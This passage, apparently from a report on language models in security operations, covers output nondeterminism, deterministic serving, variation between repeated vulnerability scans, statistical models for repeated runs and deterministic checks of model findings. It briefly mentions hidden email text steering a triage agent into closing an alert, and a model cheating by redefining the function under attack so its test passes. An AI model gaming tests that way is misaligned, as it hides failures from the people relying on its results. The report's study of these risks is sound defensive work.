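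The outputs may at first differ by only a few characters. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects "active" records in one run and "active" or "pending" records in another. In an investigation, a query for the past day's logins would miss an intruder who logged in two days ago, while a query for the past week's would not.

These differences accumulate quickly. If an agent takes 20 actions, and each has a 95 per cent chance of matching the corresponding action in an earlier run, the whole sequence matches only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Different sequences can still lead to the same correct finding. Runs may also differ for reasons unrelated to the model, for instance because somebody added an address to the threat-intelligence database overnight.

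### Seeds, pinned versions and self-hosting

A fixed seed is the easiest remedy where a service offers one, but it controls only the random draws. According to Suzuki, providers describe seeds as "best effort". Pinning a version (requesting a specific release instead of the newest) avoids planned upgrades, but it doesn't control the hardware, and providers retire old versions on a few months' notice.

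An organisation gains more control by running an open-weight model on its own servers, as Hugging Face did during its July incident. It can then keep the weights, instructions and serving software unchanged, but it has to buy or rent GPUs and employ people to maintain them. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best commercial ones.

Self-hosting doesn't remove the batch effect. Suzuki ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on a single GPU and sent it requests from eight senders at once. The output varied on 58 of the 70 requests, and the verdict varied on 5. Suzuki then switched on a batch-invariant mode, in which the server adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Across all 350 outputs, each request now gave the same text every time, to the last character, but the run took 18 per cent longer.

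### The cost of deterministic serving

Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant code with its 2025 analysis, and all thousand of its answers about Richard Feynman were identical when it used that code. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent with SGLang's mode and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

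Later measurements vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced a busy server's throughput by up to 74 per cent on much larger models. In one test, the time to generate a single token for each of 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper about its own system, reports a delay of about 1.8 per cent, using custom code and a fixed set of software. These studies used different models and hardware and measured different kinds of delay, so none of their figures predicts the slowdown for a particular SOC.

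The slowdown from deterministic processing also depends on how many requests need identical output. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which had to be deterministic. That one forced the whole batch onto the slower code and cut the server's throughput by 56 per cent. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at full speed, checking only the requests that need it against a deterministic calculation, and redoing any part that differs.

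Another approach keeps the fast code and fixes the size of the batch. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and then fill any empty places in the batch with dummy entries, so that the GPU always adds in the same order. In the same 32-request test, this took 32.6 milliseconds per step. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size for each deployment. Fixing the batch size wastes computation when few requests are waiting. Zhao and colleagues' method suits a SOC that reprocesses a month of alerts overnight better than one that needs a quick answer about a single laptop.

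The established deterministic modes are also incomplete. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta and lists the models that have passed its tests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared models' raw scores under different batch sizes and other changes in how the server divides up its work. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang matched every time. All four produced mismatches in every type of test with Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list. Mismatched scores don't necessarily change the text, but they show that a mode called "deterministic" doesn't guarantee identical scores. Their own server, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, although it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

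Even a working batch-invariant mode may produce different output on different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the results of ordinary batch-invariant code still depend on the type of GPU, and proposes stricter arithmetic to remove that dependence. Server settings can also affect the output. When Suzuki lowered the amount of prompt text the server could process in one step and submitted eight items at once, more than 110 of 776 outputs changed, despite the batch-invariant mode.

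### What repeatable output is good for

After an incident, a complete log shows what the model received and returned. Replay also lets investigators test how changing the input affects the output. Suppose an agent closed an alert about an email containing hidden text that described the email as an approved test. Investigators can resubmit the same material without the hidden text. If the system is deterministic and the verdict changes, removing the text caused the change. If the model's output varies between runs, the verdict might have changed anyway, so they would have to run both versions many times.

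Replaying a run requires careful records. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the exact versions of the model and serving software, the numerical precision, the state of the cache and the rules for forming batches. For an agent, Hydari and Iqbal would add the full text sent to the model and every tool's response. The replay should use those stored responses instead of running the tools again, because the outside data may have changed and the tools could repeat actions such as disconnecting a laptop.

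Regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work, benefit even more from determinism. Suppose a SOC rewrites its triage instructions and reruns 500 old alerts. If two runs normally disagree on 8 per cent of the alerts, about the rate Suzuki measured for Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts, about 40 verdicts will differ even if the new instructions have no effect. On a deterministic system, every changed verdict comes from the new instructions, so an analyst can review only the alerts whose verdicts changed.

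Audits are a weaker reason to require identical outputs. Suzuki argues that an auditor should be able to regenerate a recorded judgement and get exactly the same text, but concedes that medical device regulations don't require this. The records must also last for at least ten years, and by then the GPU that produced them may no longer be on sale, leaving the auditor with only the stored output.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* suggests requiring identical text only where it is necessary for the product or the audit, and otherwise comparing task outcomes. This is the sensible standard for most security work, because two incident summaries that identify the same intruder and the same compromised machines are equally useful even if every sentence is different.

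### Repeatability and stability

Determinism doesn't make an answer correct, and a repeatable mistake can be worse than an occasional one. Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious email to ten employees, and the model's probabilities for each copy are those in the table. At a temperature of zero, all ten copies get through. At a temperature of 1, with a separate draw for each copy, there is a 94 per cent chance that the model flags at least one, which might be enough to alert the SOC. However, the higher temperature also makes verdicts on harmless emails more random.

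Repeatability means that exactly the same input gives the same output. It differs from stability, which means that the answer stays the same when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. If a programmer renames a variable from "filename" to "f", the program behaves exactly as before, but the model receives a different input, so even a deterministic model may give a different answer.

In December 2023, Ullah, Han and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, tested eight models on 228 pieces of code. Renaming functions or variables could make even the most advanced models, such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, answer wrongly in 26 per cent of cases, and adding library functions could do so in 17 per cent. Those models are long out of date, but a newer one showed a similar weakness two years later, when Fei and colleagues' harmless function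 calls ruined Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on JavaScript.

Suzuki's own deterministic system also gave repeatable verdicts that varied with the hardware. It reproduced every verdict on one type of GPU, but on another type 30 of 650 verdicts (about one in twenty) changed, although the model and the text it received were identical. Two machines of the second type agreed with each other on every verdict.

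Instability also makes it harder to interpret a replay of the suspicious email. If deleting the hidden text changes the verdict, the attacker's instruction may have been responsible, or the model may have been so close to a tie that any edit would have changed the verdict. Investigators can distinguish the two by leaving the hidden text in, deleting an unimportant sentence of similar length, or several in turn, and checking whether the verdict still changes.

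A software team can test a model's stability before relying on it. The team takes code with a known flaw, such as the upload function from earlier, and writes a dozen versions with different variable names, spacing, comments and function order. It does the same with a repaired copy. The model should find the flaw in every version of the original and in none of the repaired ones. This test is usually more useful than a guarantee of identical output for identical input, because attackers choose the names in their own scripts and can keep changing them until the model classifies a script as harmless.

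## Measuring variation between runs and deciding how many runs to make

Scanning the same code twice with a language model may produce two different lists of flaws. When Semgrep ran the same scan three times on one application, it got 3, 6 and 11 findings. Before relying on any one list, a team needs to know how much the results vary between runs and whether another run is worth its cost.

### Repeated scans of the same code

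Snyk, which sells the static analysis tool Snyk Code, tested this on ten small JavaScript applications. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude scan each application five times with the same prompt, for 250 runs in total. (The lead author is the same Liran Tal who recommended using models as assistants instead of scanners.) Another 50 runs used Snyk Code, which gave the same results every time. Its 44 findings served as the reference list.

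When a Claude configuration found a flaw on the list, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 matches). Findings outside the list were much less stable, with 80 of 161 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five. Configurations also differed widely. Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced only 5 extra findings, each in at least two runs, while Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, 37 of them in only one run.

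These results are only limited evidence that Claude reports real flaws more consistently than false ones, because the reference list comes from Snyk's own product. A match shows only that Claude agreed with Snyk Code, and a real flaw that Snyk Code missed counts as an extra finding. In one application, all 25 Claude runs reported a database injection flaw that was missing from the list, and Tal and colleagues concede that it is probably real. In another, all 25 runs wrongly reported an injection flaw in a function that only prints the query to a log, with no database involved.

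The scoring may also exaggerate the contrast. Claude got credit for a match if it named the right type of flaw, even in the wrong place, but two extra findings counted as the same only if the file and line matched. If Claude placed the same extra flaw on line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next, the flaw could count as two unstable findings. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that the list is circular and the scoring lenient, and they plan to add an independent list.

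*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a test with more repetitions on a larger program. Its harness uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious places in the code and then asks a model about each one. The researchers scanned Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5 mini, giving the model the same 8,115 places each time. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but comparing only these totals would miss most of the variation. Altogether, the runs reported 243 different findings, of which only 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 appeared in just one.

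Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) also saw results change between runs when they tested six models on WordPress plugins in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*. They tried five prompts on each of four plugins with a known flaw, for 20 combinations per model, and repeated everything three times. Qwen 3.5 found the known flaw every time in 7 of the 20 combinations, but its result changed between repetitions in 10.

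Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same result all three times in 19 of the 20 combinations. The published detection rates imply that 10 of those 19 were misses. Neef and colleagues compare the least consistent models, which were consistent in 50 per cent of combinations, to a coin flip. This slightly understates their consistency, because three coin flips all agree only 25 per cent of the time.

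Newer models vary too. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports differences of up to 30 per cent between runs in the number of findings and their severity rankings, despite identical prompts. Eleven of the company's security staff spent a month testing the model. Tenable sells conventional scanners, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and it doesn't say how many runs it compared or how it calculated the figure. If Mythos Preview behaves as GPT-5 mini did on Pillow, the set of findings varies more between runs than the number of findings does.

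### Overlap scores

A better measure compares the findings themselves. The most common is the Jaccard overlap, *J*, which is the number of findings that two runs share divided by the number of different findings they report between them:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If one run reports 20 flaws, another reports 25 and 15 appear in both, the two runs have reported 30 different flaws and *J* is 15/30, or 0.5. On average, each run has found (1 + *J*)/2 of those 30 flaws, or 75 per cent.

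Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and harness twice each on a production codebase. Counting only flaws that survived their review, they found that the overlap between a combination's two runs ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. A single run therefore found, on average, between 68 and 91 per cent of the flaws that the two runs found together. These percentages exclude flaws that both runs missed, and there may be many of them.

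High overlap between runs can therefore be misleading. On the largest application in Snyk's test, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort was perfectly stable, but in all five runs it missed every listed flaw that would let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

The score also depends on how the team decides whether two findings match. The overlap is lower if matches must have the same line number than if they only need the same type of flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde grouped findings by root cause, which is closer to what a developer cares about, because one fix should deal with the whole group.

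Overlap is harder to measure for prose such as incident summaries. Akgul's *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)* describes a study of almost 3,000 people in which automated measures of consistency often disagreed with people's judgements. A SOC can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing facts instead of wording, for example by checking whether two summaries name the same compromised accounts.

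### Tasks with less variation

Some security tasks give more consistent results between runs than searching for flaws does. Jajodia and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeat their incident-analysis exercises three times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. The scores changed little in most categories, though GPT-4o's fluctuated more on the harder tasks. The models often used different commands to reach the same answer. Consistent answers are probably easier to get when the question has one definite answer, such as which address scanned the network, than when the model has to decide what to look for.

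These scores are averages over many questions, so they could hide the kind of changes that Qwen 3.5 showed. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) reports results for individual queries, each run five times. Most queries got exactly the same score each time, but about 5 per cent swung between completely right and completely wrong. An analyst who runs a query only once can't tell whether it is one of these.

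Narrowing the task may also reduce variation. *AgentLens* (2026) presents a tool that maps the paths through an AI agent's code before looking for flaws in the agent. With the map fixed, five runs on the coding agent Aider each found 7 or 8 confirmed flaws. The researchers compared only the counts, though, so the flaws may have differed from run to run.

A SOC can measure variation by running a few hundred of its old alerts through the model several times and counting how many verdicts change. It should count the changes for real attacks separately, because otherwise the many easy, harmless alerts will make the model look stable.

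### What five independent runs would find

Suppose each run has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, and the runs are independent. The probability that at least one of *n* runs finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each run has a probability *p* = 0.3 of finding the flaw, five runs have an 83 per cent chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵) and a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it every time (0.3⁵). Nine runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once.

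This is too optimistic when 0.3 is an average over many flaws. Suppose that on each run a model has a 60 per cent chance of finding each flaw in one half of a program's flaws, and never finds the other half. Its average detection rate is 30 per cent, but five runs find only about 49 per cent of the flaws, and more runs cannot raise that above half.

Something similar happened in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), where an agent tried to write programs that would trigger 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It triggered 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. If every flaw had been equally hard, the agent would have triggered about 79 of them at least once, but it triggered only 63. The researchers then retried the other 37. At the average success rate of 54 per cent, the agent would have triggered about 20 of them on the next attempt. It triggered one, and further attempts added none.

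### Allowing for easy and hard flaws

The beta-binomial model deals with this by giving each flaw its own detection probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Two parameters, α and β, set the shape of the distribution. The average probability is α/(α + β), and the smaller the sum α + β, the more the flaws differ from each other. The probability that *n* runs all miss a flaw is

[β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + *n* − 1)/(α + β + *n* − 1)].

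If the average is 0.3 and α and β sum to 6.8, then α is 2.04 and β is 4.76. The first run has a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Each miss is evidence that the flaw is hard to find, so after four misses the fifth run has only a 19 per cent chance.

| | Independent runs, *p* = 0.3 | Beta-binomial, average 0.3, α + β = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least once in 5 runs | 83% | 75% |
| Found at least once in 10 runs | 97% | 89% |
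| Found in all 5 runs | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Runs needed for a 95% chance | 9 | 18 |

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* ran 50 models ten times each on 50 publicly known flaws and fitted a beta-binomial model to the results. It reports a parameter κ of about 6.8 as a sign of substantial overdispersion, meaning that the results varied more than they would if the runs were independent.

The right-hand column of the table is a reasonable illustration of κ = 6.8, assuming that κ is α + β. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which follows the same approach, calls κ the concentration and notes that a smaller value means more overdispersion. This fits the usual definition of concentration as α + β. The column would change if *Silent Failures* defined κ differently.

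*HoF-Bench* also explains overdispersion as repeated runs agreeing less often than independent coin flips would. But in a standard beta-binomial model, two runs on the same flaw agree more often than that, because both tend to find an easy flaw and miss a hard one.

*Silent Failures* deliberately used flaws that models sometimes found and sometimes missed. An ordinary program also contains flaws that a model always finds or never finds, so the paper's average detection rate and κ may not apply to it.

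A team can estimate these parameters for its own model with few repetitions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) used a beta-binomial model to predict the share of coding tasks that each of 16 models would complete in all five runs. The predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points with data from two runs of each task, and by 1.5 points with data from three. Assuming that every task had the same pass rate gave an error of about 34 points. The same reasoning applies to security tasks, although the study did not test them.

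Testing many flaws a few times is also more useful than testing a few flaws many times. The correlation between two runs on the same flaw is 1/(α + β + 1), according to *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), which applies the same distribution to disease outbreaks. Here the correlation is about 0.13. Under the paper's variance formula, ten runs on one flaw provide about as much information about the model's average detection rate as one run on each of five different flaws.

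### Union, majority and intersection

After several runs, the team has to combine the results. It can keep everything any run reported (the union), only what more than half of the runs reported (the majority), or only what every run reported (the intersection).

Suppose a program has 20 flaws and 100 harmless places. On average, a run finds 30 per cent of the flaws and wrongly reports 10 per cent of the harmless places. The table uses the beta-binomial model with α + β = 6.8 for both groups.

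| Rule | Real flaws missed, out of 20 | False positives | Reports to check | Model runs to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 14 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| Union of five | 5.1 | 33.9 | 48.8 | 5 |
| Majority of five | 15.7 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Intersection of five | 19.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 |

The union finds by far the most flaws, but someone has to check three times as many reports as after a single run. The majority vote removes most false positives, but it misses more real flaws than a single run, at five times the price, because it amplifies whatever the model usually does. If a model finds a flaw in 80 per cent of independent runs, a majority of five will include it 94 per cent of the time, but if the model finds it in 30 per cent of runs, that falls to 16 per cent.

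Studies that combine different models found the same trade-off. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025) gained precision but lost recall when they required more models to agree. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) describes a compromise with three models, each reading a different representation of the code. A two-out-of-three vote improved accuracy, precision and recall by about 2 per cent over the best-known representation, the raw code. The improvement rose to about 5 per cent when the researchers also kept everything flagged on its own by the raw-code model, which had the strongest recall.

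Majority votes suit triage better, because every alert needs a verdict, but they can create false confidence. In the earlier example, the SOC's model flagged about 100 harmless alerts a day. If these errors were independent between runs, a majority vote of five runs would reduce them to about one every ten days, while the union would increase them to nearly 500 a day. If the model made the same errors every time, both rules would leave about 100 a day. Most of the log queries that researchers repeated got identical scores, so a SOC should expect many of its model's errors to remain after a vote.

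*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses majority votes in simulations to estimate how common a category is. When the correlation between repeated judgements was 0.5, the confidence intervals contained the true share only 40 per cent of the time. A beta-binomial model raised this to 75 per cent, which is still too low.

A team searching for flaws usually does best with the union of findings from all its runs, if it can check each one easily. It can start with the findings that appeared most often and work down the list. Frequency isn't proof, however, since Claude reported the same nonexistent database flaw in all 25 runs.

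### Choosing the number of runs

Each additional run produces fewer new findings. In the Pillow test, an average run produced 55 per cent of the findings from all ten runs, three runs combined produced 76 per cent and five produced 86 per cent. The second run added 32 findings on average and the third added 18. At about $161 a run, each new finding cost roughly $5 in the second run and $9 in the third, before anyone had checked it.

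The researchers also estimated how many findings ten runs had left undiscovered, using a method called Chao2 that ecologists developed for counting species. If *m* runs produce *Q*₁ findings that appear exactly once and *Q*₂ that appear exactly twice, the number still unseen is about

((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂).

For example, if five runs produce 12 findings that appear once and 9 that appear twice, further runs will probably produce about 6 new ones. For Pillow, the estimate was about 59 more, or 302 in total. A team can stop when the expected number of new findings no longer justifies another run. The estimate includes false positives, though, and excludes flaws that this model and harness will never report.

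Developers had since patched 21 vulnerabilities in the version of Pillow that the researchers scanned. The harness's fixed rules passed only five of these to the model. A typical run found one of the five, and ten runs together found four. Repetition therefore helped considerably with the flaws the model saw, but no number of runs would have found the other 16.

Neef and colleagues got a similar result with a plugin called Responsive Lightbox. Its code makes visitors' input safe but then alters it in a way that lets an attacker insert a script. The models detected the first step and reported no problem. The researchers ran each of five prompts three times on six models, and all 90 attempts failed.

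Once repeated runs find few new flaws, switching to another model is often a better use of money. Galea Curmi and Wilde's 48 runs found 265 confirmed flaws. The best configuration found 160 of them in its two runs, and 38 were found by only one model. In *Silent Failures*, the strongest model was likely to find about 27 of the 50 flaws in one run. Repeated scans would cost $41 to give it an 80 per cent chance of finding at least 45, whereas a mixture of cheap models could reach the same target for under $1. These figures cover only scanning, and checking the extra reports from several cheap models could easily cost more than $40 in engineer time.

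Several runs of a cheap model may also work better than one run of an expensive model. On Pillow, one run of GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and reported 127 findings, fewer than the average of 134 for GPT-5 mini. Ten runs of GPT-5 mini cost about $1,600 and covered at least 97 per cent of what each of three stronger models had reported. But nobody had confirmed those findings, and the harness had divided the work into small, simple questions.

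Measuring a model's success rate takes many more runs than finding most of what the model can find. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four older models attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. Each model broke into all three of the server's services in 25 to 85 of its runs. Even with 100 runs, a success rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. After five runs with no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

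Erdem's test also shows why a team should record the reason each run ended. Anthropic's service was overloaded during part of the test, and the resulting errors cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. An earlier draft of the paper counted those errors as refusals.

### When a finding disappears

A scan can come back clean because the model missed a flaw, yet security teams often treat a clean scan as evidence that a repair worked. If a model finds a certain flaw in 30 per cent of runs, and a developer changes the code without fixing it, the next scan has a 70 per cent chance of missing the flaw. Five scans in a row would all miss it 17 per cent of the time. *Agentic Security* (2026) mentions two customers who repeated a scan of unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. If their software had automatically closed any finding missing from the latest scan, it would have recorded repairs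 that nobody had made.

A new finding is just as ambiguous. The latest change may have introduced the flaw, or it may have been there for years without earlier scans detecting it. Comparing the new scan with the combined findings of several earlier ones makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Variation also weakens a scan that has to pass before developers can release their code. If the model reports a flaw in 30 per cent of runs and a developer can repeat a failed scan, the code will pass in an average of 1.4 attempts. This can happen without any dishonesty, because developers normally repeat unreliable tests that fail for no obvious reason. A finding should therefore stay open until someone has shown that it was false or that the flaw is gone, even if later scans omit it.

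### Variation as an advantage

Some people in the field consider variation useful. zkSecurity, which sells repeated AI scans, compares them to fuzzing, where nobody expects the first random input to crash the program. Each run may follow a different line of reasoning, so the company argues that customers should ask how much the runs have covered over time. Tenable, which has the opposite commercial interest, agrees that variation is an asset for exploratory work when an expert reviews the results, but considers it unsuitable for audits.

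The HAWK attack supports this argument because only one of the two copies of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to use the central idea. If the model had been deterministic and had discarded the idea, running it again on the same input would have produced the same result.

The comparison with fuzzing is limited, however, because trying another random input costs almost nothing, whereas a scan of Pillow cost $161 and produced more than a hundred claims that someone had to check. Trying more strategies also does not guarantee more success. In Erdem's test, GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in 100 runs and fully succeeded in 56 of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48 strategies and fully succeeded in 85.

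Variation between runs is most of a problem when the model's answer is the final decision, as in closing an alert. Even then, a SOC can make some use of the variation by running the model several times and sending any alert with conflicting verdicts to an analyst. Akgul recommends this kind of escalation and suggests tracking consistency alongside error rates. Conflicting verdicts identify alerts that are difficult for the model, but not those it consistently gets wrong.

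## Checking the model's findings with deterministic tests

A test that doesn't depend on the model's judgement can expose a mistake that the model repeats on every run. The main safeguard against both error and variation is therefore to have the model propose a flaw, a repair or a response, and a fixed procedure decide whether to accept it. According to XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities*, even smarter models will need this check, because a model reasons about what ought to happen in a program and doesn't observe what does. That is a little too strong, since an agent with tools can run the program and read the result. Even so, the decision should rest on the result itself rather than the agent's account of it.

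### One flaw from report to rule

Suppose a model reviews the code of an online bookshop and reports an SQL injection in the page where staff look up orders by surname. The page builds its database command by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"`

If someone types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a surname, the command becomes

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'`

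Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every order, and the page should list them all. This is still only a claim, because another part of the program might reject such text before it reaches this line.

An engineer starts a separate copy of the shop containing ten invented orders. Searching for a surname that is in none of them returns nothing, but searching for the attack text returns all ten. This confirms the flaw, and anyone can repeat the test.

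The developer then changes the page to use a parameterised query, which sends the surname to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs it as an instruction. The repair has to pass two tests. A search for the attack text must return nothing, and a search for "Taylor" must still return Taylor's order. A repair that rejected any text containing "or" would pass the first test but fail the second, because "Taylor" contains those letters.

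Finally, the team writes a static analysis rule that flags any database command built by joining text to a variable. The rule flags the old page and ignores the repaired one. It also flags the returns page, which was not among the model's findings. From then on, the rule runs on every change to the code, so the shop no longer needs a model to catch this pattern.

### Reproducing the flaw

A working attack is the best evidence that a flaw exists, provided that the test can't pass by accident. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had models write Java programs to exploit 20 known flaws. A program counted as a success if it finished without an error and printed a marker, which it was supposed to do only after checking for the expected damage. Where static analysis had supplied a suspected path through the code, the program also had to reach the end of that path. In 338 runs, 116 programs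 met these criteria, but 51 of them (44 per cent) never reached the code that contained the flaw, so they had not demonstrated it.

One of the suspected paths, for an SQL injection in an application called JeecgBoot, ended at a line in the application's own filter that logs the words "SQL Injection!". A program that reaches that line has probably shown only that the filter detected an attack, not that the attack succeeded.

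Many of these accidents can be caught by running the attack on two versions of the software, since it should work on the vulnerable version and fail on the repaired one. *ExploreRepair* (2026) had to drop 5 of the 40 flaws in an existing benchmark because their tests already passed on the vulnerable version, so they would have approved a patch that did nothing. Even this comparison can mislead. *PoCo* (2025), which deals with programs that run on blockchains, gives the example of an attack that needs two steps. A test that performs only the first step never reaches the flaw, but it still stops working if the repair happens to block that step.

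Some attacks produce no visible result, so the test has to measure something else, such as the response time. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, describes an agent that suspected an SQL injection flaw in Z-Push, a program that synchronises email and calendars. In a timing test, the attack text typically tells the database to pause for a few seconds before replying. A busy server could also cause one late reply, so XBOW's software repeated the requests and compared them with harmless ones. It reported the flaw only once the delay was consistent.

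*SmartPoC* (2025) warns that a model can also cheat by redefining the function it is supposed to attack so that the test passes. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) guards against invented successes with a challenge-response check. Such a checker could, for instance, put a new random number in a protected file before each attempt and accept only an attack that returns the number. The system scanned 50 widely used programs and produced 510 proofs that an attacker could gain some new ability, such as running code or reading files. Automatic proof makes findings more trustworthy, but it can still leave more of them than people have time to review. The researchers had time to select only 100 for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE identifiers (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) when they published.

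The IBM pipeline that scanned Pillow ten times also has a testing stage. An agent builds each program in an isolated environment, tries to trigger one finding, and the harness restores the environment before the next attempt. Across 14 projects, *The History Is the Detector* reports these outcomes for the 2,933 flaws that the model claimed to have found:

| Outcome | Findings |
|---|---|
| Evidence from running the program, such as a crash | 644 |
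| Rejected as harmless or not exploitable | 1,099 |
| An argument from the code, but no evidence from running it | 382 |
| Not yet tested | 808 |

Testing therefore rejected more than half of the findings that reached it. Only 62 of the 644 received the strictest label, which requires a working exploit. If the harness had recorded only "proved" and "not proved", the 808 findings in the last row would look as harmless as the 1,099 rejected ones.

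Reproducing a finding proves that one input causes one bad effect in one configuration, but a failed attempt proves much less, since the agent may not have found the right input.

### Combining the model with static analysis

Static analysis can run first to narrow down which code the model examines. It can report a suspicious path through a program, but it doesn't work out which input would make the program follow that path. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), an agent then tries to write that input. The IBM pipeline uses fixed rules mainly to save money. The rules matched about 745,000 places in 15 projects, and a deterministic filter cut these to 293,000 before the model judged any of them.

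Its researchers also tested the arrangement on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 flaws that wolfSSL's developers announced later. With the inexpensive GPT-5 mini, the pipeline found 33 of them. OpenAI's security scanner found 22 with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's published harness found 15 with Claude Opus 4.8, and a harness from Visa found 3 with the same Claude model. A cheap model that is told where to look can evidently compete with stronger ones that have to search for themselves. However, the pipeline also reported more findings in total, 103 and 70 with two different models against 52 from OpenAI's scanner, and nobody has established how many of the extra ones are false. The pipeline's developers also ran the comparison themselves, on only one program.

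Every system missed the same 21 of the 64 flaws. In one of them, the code reused a number that must be different for every encrypted message. No single line is wrong in such a case, so a rule that matches dangerous lines can't detect the flaw.

The order can also be reversed, so that the model first describes the program and static analysis then searches it. The bookshop's developers may have written their own function, `run_query`, which passes text to the database. A general-purpose scanner has no rule for this function, but a model can read it and add it to the scanner's list of dangerous destinations. The scanner then traces every path to it and gives the same result each time. *TyPatch* (2026) describes a tool, IRIS, that does this for CodeQL, a widely used static analyser.

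The scanner will apply a wrong description as consistently as a correct one. If the model records that the function `clean_text` makes input safe, when it only removes spaces, the scanner will miss every attack that passes through that function. *QLPro* (2025) observes that model-written rules can be no better than the descriptions behind them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) criticises IRIS, QLPro and similar tools for using a model's output without an independent check. A finding reported by both the model and the scanner still needs to be reproduced, whichever runs first.

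Models also work well alongside fuzzers, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed in August 2025. In the final, run by the US military research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems worked unaided for about 143 hours. They searched open-source programs for flaws, most of them planted by the organisers, and tried to repair them. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran ordinary fuzzers on the same 63 flaws and found 34: 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven finalists each found 7 to 16 flaws that the fuzzers missed. The researchers largely credit the language models, which could work out complicated file formats that random changes rarely produce.

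The finalists also discovered 25 previously unknown flaws in real code and patched 12. Their systems were hard to reuse because they depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and found 10 new bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

### Turning a finding into a permanent rule

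A deterministic rule eliminates variation between runs for the one pattern it covers. The blog post *LLMs are great at finding bugs, terrible at finding them twice* (2025) recommends writing such a rule for SQL commands built by joining text. It advises teams to keep using the model to discover new patterns, but to stop relying on it for any pattern they understand well enough to write down. The post is an opinion piece without measurements, but its reasoning is sound.

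Models can write the rules too, usually from a patch, which shows the code before and after the repair. *Beyond Compilation Feedback* (2026) says the rule should, at a minimum, fire on the vulnerable version and not on the fixed one. Its system also shows the model what the static analyser tracked internally, which helps explain why a rule didn't fire. In an example from *QLCoder* (2025), the model writes a CodeQL rule that follows untrusted data from a web request to a function that reads XML files. The rule doesn't fire if the code has disabled the XML reader's dangerous feature.

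A model can easily learn to detect the repair instead of the flaw. The most obvious addition in the bookshop's repair is the parameterised query, and a rule that looked for it would flag all the safe pages. The IBM pipeline therefore checks that each rule matches something in the code from before the repair. The pipeline started with 19,325 serious flaws, could verify the repairs for only 2,710, and eventually produced 1,033 rules from those.

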